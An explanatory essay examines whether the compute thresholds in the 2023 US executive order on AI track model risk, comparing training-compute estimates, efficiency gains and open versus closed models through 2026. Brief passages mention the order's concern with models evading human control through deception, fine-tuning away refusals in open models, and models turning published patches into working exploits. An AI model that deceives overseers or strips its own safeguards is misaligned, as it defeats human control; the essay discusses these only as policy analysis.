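# Do the compute thresholds in the 2023 US executive order on AI target risk?

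## What the order required and what the three authors said about it

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of its roughly 20,000 words instructed federal agencies to study AI and write guidelines for it. One short section applied directly to private companies, requiring them to report to the government on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a quantity that no developer was publicly known to have used. This figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model's developer. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

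The day after Biden signed the order, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani published a short commentary, *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They doubted that a compute threshold could identify which individual models are risky, though they thought the government might still learn something about the field from the reports. Their doubt was about using the amount of computation, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure.

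### Training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training consists of repeatedly running text through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

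People often confuse this total with a machine's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. The total also depends on how long the machine runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take more than half a million A100s.

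For the language models of 2023 there was a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the factor of 6 comes from. When a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. For each layer, this involves two calculations, one for the layer's own weights and one for the signal passed back to the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. If the developer trains on the same text several times, the result is multiplied by the number of times. In models that activate only some of their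 parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

Falcon 180B makes a convenient example, because its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, published both of the numbers needed. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, report 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, and describe the run as the largest openly documented one. The rule gives

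6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

The paper also reports its own total of 43,500 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is about 3.76 × 10^24 operations, within one per cent of the earlier figure. The order's threshold was about 26 times higher.

The order defined a floating-point operation and an integer operation but did not specify which stages of training to count. Developers usually follow the main training run, called pre-training, with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method of counting existed, and recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. The omission hardly mattered in 2023, because the threshold was 26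 times the compute used to train the largest documented open model.

### Section 4.2 of the order

The reporting duty is in section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duty on two groups.

The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful across a wide range of contexts, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear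 weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected the training process against intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
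- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The second group was any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

All of this left open which models and clusters were big enough. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for that, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three numbers applied:

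- 10^26 operations for any model;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The three thresholds were therefore placeholders. Two measure total operations, and the third, for clusters, measures operations per second. A cluster exactly at the limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at peak speed, would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical use in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, at which the cluster would take about 23 to 39 days. The 4,096 A100 chips that trained Falcon 180B had a combined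 peak of about 1.3 × 10^18 operations per second, and would have needed about two and a half years at that speed to reach 10^26.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* with Koessler, estimated when the order came out that the cluster limit equalled roughly 50,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip. He said there was no public information about any cluster of that size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *On the Executive Order*, a close reading of the whole text, and concluded that probably no existing model qualified, though OpenAI's GPT-4 might have. Heim and Koessler likewise say the thresholds were designed for future models. As of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, though by one estimate a single biological model had passed the lower threshold.

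The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does not quite match its interim thresholds, because the definition concerns what a model can do and the thresholds measure the compute used to train it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The AI Executive Order*, pointed out that the thresholds cover "any" model above them and do not expressly require it to be a dual-use foundation model. This matters most for biology, because a model trained mainly on DNA sequences hardly counts as trained on "broad data", as the definition requires. The 10^23 threshold would therefore have covered very few models unless Commerce took "any model" literally.

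Crossing a threshold only required the developer to file a report. The developer needed no licence or approval, could release the model however it liked, and did not have to run safety tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had chosen to run. Heim and Koessler argue that the duty still put strong pressure on companies to test their models and secure the weights, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That is plausible, but the pressure worked through reputation, so a developer that did not mind looking irresponsible could file a report with little in it and carry on.

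### The post

Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani were writing about openness, especially open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Their post spends a few paragraphs on the threshold. They had sorted the AI policies then under discussion into six groups by their effect on openness, and they found something from five of the groups in the order. The missing group was licensing and liability, which they considered hostile to openness because licensing would let only approved companies build the most advanced models, and heavy enough liability for what users do would amount to a ban on releasing weights. Since the order included neither, they judged it on balance "good news for those who favor openness in AI". They praised its measures to protect the likely targets of misuse, such as better screening of customers who buy synthetic DNA. Their sharpest complaint was that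 the order lacked transparency requirements, and Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* highlighted this complaint when it recommended the post.

Others criticized the threshold much more harshly. Mowshowitz collected responses in a companion post, *reactions to the executive order*, including one from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called it a mistake to base reporting on computation at all. Ng expected ordinary small companies to reach the threshold as computers improved, and wanted government to regulate applications of AI rather than the models. The three authors did not go that far. They wrote that the registry "is not a deal breaker for open foundation models", because every open model to date fell well below 10^26. The Falcon calculation supports this. They added that it remained to be seen whether the threshold would stay fixed.

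The three authors did see a gap in the order. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it with far less compute than the original training took. The result may behave very differently, and nobody has to register it. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning all of Falcon 180B on a billion further tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, which is one part in 3,500 of the original run and a tiny fraction of the order's threshold. However, the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model already covers a model that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, so its drafters had thought of fine-tuning, at least as a reason to look at the original. The order also leaves open whether the operations used to train a model above the threshold count toward a fine-tuned copy's total. In 2023 all the open models were below the threshold, so for them the gap existed however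 the operations were counted.

The authors thought developers could also find other ways around the duty, and might do so if reporting became a burden. The market could then split between frontier models of any size and models that developers kept just under 10^26 operations. This prediction depends entirely on how burdensome the reports would be. Mowshowitz replied that they would cost very little compared with the computation. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost around $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental, and a company seems unlikely to redesign a training run that expensive to avoid filing reports. The authors partly conceded this in an endnote, observing that the savings from efficient training were a far bigger incentive to use less compute than any reporting rule.

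They also raised the possibility of a heavier duty, which would change that balance, writing that the registry "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements". They said the government might instead use the registry in ways more compatible with openness, and did not say which they thought more likely. But their objection to licensing bears on the threshold. They argued that as the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls, enforcing a licensing scheme requires ever more intrusive surveillance. If the cost falls partly because training methods improve, and not just because chips get cheaper, then a fixed number of operations also produces a more capable model each year, and a threshold that marks the frontier in 2023 will no longer mark it later.

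The authors knew that the number was provisional. In another endnote they called the threshold a "stand-in" until the Secretary of Commerce determined which models had dangerous capabilities. The words they quote there come from section 4.2(c), a separate provision under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. The main duty has a similar clause, in 4.2(b), so the endnote is right in substance, but the two clauses differ. The interim test in 4.2(c) was narrower, since a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster at the 10^20 limit. Section 4.2(c) also required the Secretary to determine when a model has "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", which is a judgement about what the model can do. Under 4.2(b) the Secretary had only to define "technical conditions", and another compute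 figure would have satisfied that. The order therefore gave less reason than the endnote suggests to expect that something better than compute would replace the number.

The post's central claim is that it is "unlikely that a compute threshold or any other predetermined criterion" could effectively anticipate how risky an individual model is. This would also apply to a limit on parameters or a list of test scores fixed in advance. The authors offered no data for the claim, and a few lines earlier they had written more cautiously that the registry's value for safety would depend partly on whether the threshold turned out to be a good proxy for risk. The claim is about individual models, and in the next sentence they allowed that the reports, taken together, "could give the government a better understanding of the landscape of risks". The contents of section 4.2(a) suit this second purpose.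 An official who knows which companies are training the largest models, where the big clusters are and what the red teams have found has learned something about the field, even if the threshold has covered several harmless models and missed a dangerous one.

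## Whether training compute predicts how risky a model is

Predicting a model's risk from its training compute relies on three correlations. More compute lowers the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. A model with lower loss can do more, and a more capable model poses more risk. Heim and Koessler think these correlations are good enough for deciding which models to examine, but they grant that none is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

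Imperfect correlations weaken when chained together. Suppose, for illustration, that compute affected risk only through three steps, each with a correlation of 0.8 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). Compute and risk would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A relationship of that strength is clear across hundreds of models, but it predicts the risk of any single model poorly. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani drew much the same distinction between individual models and the wider landscape in 2023.

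### From compute to capability

Researchers predict loss from compute using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. These laws hold for a given model design and training method, and they are not guaranteed to keep holding. The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these tasks even larger models did better again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, partly because testers often give credit only for exactly right answers.

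Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues in detail against relying on these two steps. Hooker, a computer scientist, then headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere. The lab turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). In her best-known example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with only 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. She also cites Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, which beat the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score for a model of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

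These examples compare parameters, which are only one of the two factors in training compute. Meta said it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over four times as many as Falcon. By the rule of thumb, the 8-billion-parameter version took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker's point survives, but the gap in compute was a factor of five, while the gap in size was a factor of 22.

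*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release date and developer. With date and developer held constant, ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 per cent. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all the models. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If both used the same compute and the less efficient model scored 50 per cent, the other would score about 78 per cent.

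For frontier models, however, Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute, because these models' training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. This supports a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models. But the figure comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the best in the first period and the best in the last, and the second of these, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was soon overtaken.

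Hooker also objected that no government had justified its choice of number, whether the order's 10^26 or the 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. According to Heim and Koessler, 10^25 covered the most advanced models of the time, and 10^26 lay just above them, where nobody yet knew what a model might be able to do. That is a reason to put a threshold near the frontier, but not evidence that danger begins there. Hooker called the thresholds precautionary and doubted that anyone could do better, because researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would emerge at which scale.

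Heim and Koessler replied that a developer cannot simply use less compute and keep the same capability, because less compute means a weaker model when methods are fixed, and methods improve gradually. This is a fairly good reply to the Falcon example, since Llama 3 came later and from a different developer. It is a weaker reply to the 41-fold spread, which remains after Mertens and colleagues account for differences in date and developer.

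### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a training method yields per operation. The most widely used estimate of how fast it rises comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They found from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 3-fold fall per year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency shared across the industry between early 2023 and late 2024, or between 3 and 4 times per year.

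Later estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10 times per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between 2 and 50. Unlike the older figure, this estimate allows for improvements in training after the main run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, and estimates a rate of 60 times per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes a lower estimate of 3.22 times per year, but it is based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, rather than on training.

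How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is assumed to fall. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 4 × 10^24, three years later.

| Efficiency gain per year | Total gain after three years | Operations needed in late 2026 for what took 10^26 in late 2023 |
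|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 × 10^23 |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^20 |

At 3 times per year, the result is almost exactly the compute used to train Falcon 180B, so a training run of that size would now produce a model about as capable as one that only just crossed the order's threshold when Biden signed it. The bottom row is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip at peak speed performs 8 × 10^20 operations in about a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the day when one consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model as the point where governing AI through compute stops being feasible. Very high rates probably describe short bursts of catching up, so they cannot be compounded over several years.

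Ho thinks much of the gain these rates measure comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models, and from a few changes in model design that help more as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents experiments that support the second explanation. It estimates a gain over about a decade of more than 3,000-fold for the largest runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. If these estimates are right, small developers benefit less than the headline rates suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure for the largest runs is extrapolated far beyond them.

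Heim and Koessler point out that lowering the threshold each year to keep up with efficiency gains would bring in more and more small companies and academics. They also point out that these gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. If the threshold stays fixed, more models cross it every year, while models trained with much less compute reach the capability it originally stood for. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

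### Reasoning models and inference compute

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training began to look worse within months. Around September 2024, developers learned to use much more compute effectively after pre-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

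Epoch AI thinks this is how OpenAI came to train GPT-5 on less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the two models as an example of rising efficiency, since GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

By rough estimates, several of the world's best models would have stayed well under the order's threshold. Each earlier GPT model took roughly 100 times the compute of the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. That puts GPT-4 at around 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,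 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after pre-training could be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. At 20 times, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. But they expected large models to gain at least as much as small ones, so models trained with more compute would mostly still perform better. GPT-5 did not fit this pattern, because OpenAI could apply the new methods faster and more cheaply to a smaller model. The change may be temporary. Epoch AI argued that reasoning training would soon grow large enough to strain the whole compute budget, and it expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

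Inference compute, the operations a model uses when answering, is a more lasting problem. Users can get better results from the same weights by letting a model think for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Nobody can know at the time of training how much users will do this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the existing rules, found that every compute threshold counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A threshold could in principle add post-training to the total, but it cannot include computation that happens after release.

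### From capability to risk

In 2023, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict a model's risk, but they gave little reason. Narayanan and Kapoor gave a reason the following year, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it, for what purpose and against what defences.

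One of their examples is phishing, in which an email lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be indistinguishable from ordinary business mail. The harm is in the page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They made a similar argument about biological weapons, writing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions a terrorist would ask along the way are general questions about biology. If the danger depends this much on circumstances outside the model, no measurement of the model will capture it, whether that is a test score or a count of training operations.

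*AI safety is not a model property* is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. The order also covered models that evade human control through deception, where much of the danger would lie in the model's own behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions even for misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted testers to study the most advanced models for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. That advice makes sense only if greater capability can create new risks, so they disagree with defenders of thresholds less than their title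 suggests.

Heim and Koessler accept most of the point about context. They say that risk depends heavily on the number and skill of malicious actors, the balance between attack and defence, and the strength of a society's institutions. They add that some dangers shrink as models improve, because a more accurate and robust model fails less often, and that nobody has the data to say whether this outweighs the dangers that grow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes starting from expected harm when setting limits for misuse, and also takes into account how the developer releases the model.

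Small models can already do some kinds of harm. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organization RAND, Puri (2026) measured how much computing power models of under 30 billion parameters would need to generate the text, sound and images used in past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Consumer hardware could generate the material for nearly all the campaigns, and ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would have been enough for any of them. The study measured the compute needed to run models, but models this small also take little compute to train. By the rule of thumb, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 160 times as many as Falcon had.

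Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough for every campaign. There is evidence for parts of that claim, including an experiment in which 7-billion-parameter models were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A lower threshold would not help much. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls took more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so limits tight enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt legitimate users. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was aimed at graver dangers. The low-compute harms show that its threshold could not measure AI risk in general, though its drafters had not claimed that it could.

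### The biological threshold

One compute threshold would not suit every risk, and the order reflected this by setting the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousand times below the general one. Falcon 180B used almost 38 times that much compute, but because it was a general language model, the 10^26 threshold applied and it fell far short of having to be reported.

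The lower threshold is consistent with Heim and Koessler's observation that specialized biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. But they were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools at all, because researchers had established few scaling laws in biology, data quality mattered much more, and a threshold low enough to be relevant would cover many developers.

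By mid-2024, the protein-sequence model xTrimoPGLM had been trained with roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, about six times the biological threshold. Hooker lists it among several models above the threshold, while Heim and Koessler knew of only one estimated to have crossed it. Many others were within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no sign that the models above the threshold were markedly more dangerous than their predecessors, which they should be if 10^23 operations marked the start of a new risk.

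She also found that developers could avoid the biological threshold, which applied to models trained "primarily" on biological data, by keeping that data below half of the total. They would then face only the general threshold of 10^26. Galactica-120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins both had biological abilities without being trained mainly on sequences. The biological threshold therefore depended on the make-up of the training data, which was no better a measure of danger than compute.

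### Dangerous abilities in the most advanced models

None of this refutes the argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, even if smaller models acquire the same abilities later. The argument concerns dangers that no existing model yet poses, such as serious help for an amateur building a biological weapon. On this view, Llama-3 8B is not a counterexample, because it outperformed an older model but could do nothing that the best models of its own day could not.

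Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In its report on the model's tests, Anthropic attributed that decision to a "large increase in capabilities". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave more than 40 partners access for defensive security work and had not originally trained the model for security purposes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

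This is good evidence that more capable models pose more risk. The attackers, the software and the defences were the same in April as in March, and a single model with greater capabilities was enough for its developer to conclude that the software industry needed time to prepare. This is also consistent with the idea that dangerous skills can come with general improvement, without anyone aiming for them.

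Mythos is weaker evidence about compute. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the model, and there appears to be no public estimate. Anthropic charged its partners five times the price of its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests a larger model, but prices also reflect demand and a shortage of chips. Mythos may well have been among the models trained with the most compute at the time, but a more capable model does not always use more, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less. Without a published figure, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Mythos would have crossed the order's threshold.

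## Open models, fine-tuning and models below the line

### Fine-tuning after release

Narayanan and colleagues saw that the registry would miss cheap, unreported fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can be cheap because it starts from weights that already hold what the model learned from trillions of tokens of text. A little further training can change which of its abilities the model uses and how it responds to requests. Fine-tuning usually takes 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. The highest share that Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. Developers also use fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and colleagues noted that this protects an open model less than a closed one, since a bad actor can fine-tune the refusals away.

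Besides the small number of operations in fine-tuning, Heim and Koessler had two reasons for counting only the main training run. First, scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there was no evidence about what a total including fine-tuning would predict. The second reason was more practical. Many people fine-tune the same model, often at companies with no connection to its developer, and each of them would have to recalculate the total, and perhaps repeat the safety tests, for every new version.

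They wanted testers to find out what others could make the original model do by fine-tuning it as part of its evaluation, and to repeat the tests periodically. That is a sensible way to deal with thousands of derived models, but it depends on the original model being above the threshold, and no open model was in 2023.

### How much compute the largest open models used

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, came much closer to the threshold than Falcon 180B had. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as Falcon. The leading open models of the next year and a half used far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of those released between May 2025 and January 2026 took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations, hardly more than Falcon.

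| Open-weight model | Developer | Year | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 4.9% |
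| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 5.8% |

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters but does not give its training compute. The model activates only about 104 billion of those parameters for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and the rule of thumb counts only the active ones. To reach the order's threshold, K3 would have needed

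10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, as the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports. With the same amount of text, K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and it would have needed about 61 trillion tokens to match Llama 3.1 405B. Its main training run was therefore very probably below 10^26.

It is harder to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept the same base model and added much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company gave no compute figure for this either. If K3's main run took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations, the later training would have had to use more compute than the main run for the total to reach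 10^26.

None of these models is known to have passed the threshold. But a developer can also release an open model without any new training, by publishing the weights of an older closed one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so publishing its weights would make it an open model well above the threshold.

An open model can fall below the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and still be about as capable as a closed model above it. Kimi K2.5, an open model, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. xAI's closed Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times as many as K2.5. That estimate is speculative, but the order's threshold would have covered Grok 4 even if the estimate is four times too high.

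### The prediction of a two-tier market

Narayanan and colleagues thought burdensome reporting might lead some developers to keep their models just under the threshold. The US order barely tested this, because Grok-3, the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. While the order was in force, a developer could stay below the threshold simply because it had no reason yet to train a larger model.

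The open models in the table are not bunched just below 10^26. Several are within a factor of about two of the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25, but for the Chinese models a shortage of chips explains this at least as well as an effort to stay under the threshold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to focus on efficiency. Moonshot is also unlikely to have been trying to stay under the European threshold, because it more than tripled the number of active parameters between K2 and K3. That increase would have brought K3 to about 10^25 operations even with no extra training text.

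Developers could arrange their training to stay below a threshold, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With errors that large, this method can't reliably distinguish a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

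A different kind of two-tier market developed, for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Google now publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes. OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b.

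Chinese developers have different incentives. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use the hardware of every firm that hosts the model. This gives a developer with few chips a reason to release its best model openly.

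### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the gap at about three months in October 2025. The gap was longer for cyber skills, where the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

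The size of the gap depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. If so, the public tests understate the gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

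Because of these gaps, a rule that covers only the leading models has some value. If a closed model above the threshold shows a dangerous new skill in testing, officials who receive the results have a few months before an open model is likely to have it too. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders. But if the open model is below the threshold, officials would not learn from the rule when it arrives or which model it is.

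Time to prepare would help with the approach that Narayanan and colleagues preferred in 2023, which was for governments to strengthen the likely targets of attacks. They did not think governments could keep capable AI away from bad actors. They expected AI to favour defenders in computer security, as earlier bug-finding tools had, because a company can find and fix bugs before it ships its software. A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 shows that even when defenders find flaws first, published fixes can help attackers before users have the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

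### What changed between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The American standards agency NIST tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws. K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. On that test, K3, an open model just behind the frontier in general ability, was far behind it in one of the skills the order singled out.

Three months later K3.1 Pro was much better at this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. Both have the same base model, so if regulators followed Heim and Koessler's advice and counted only pre-training, the two would have the same training compute.

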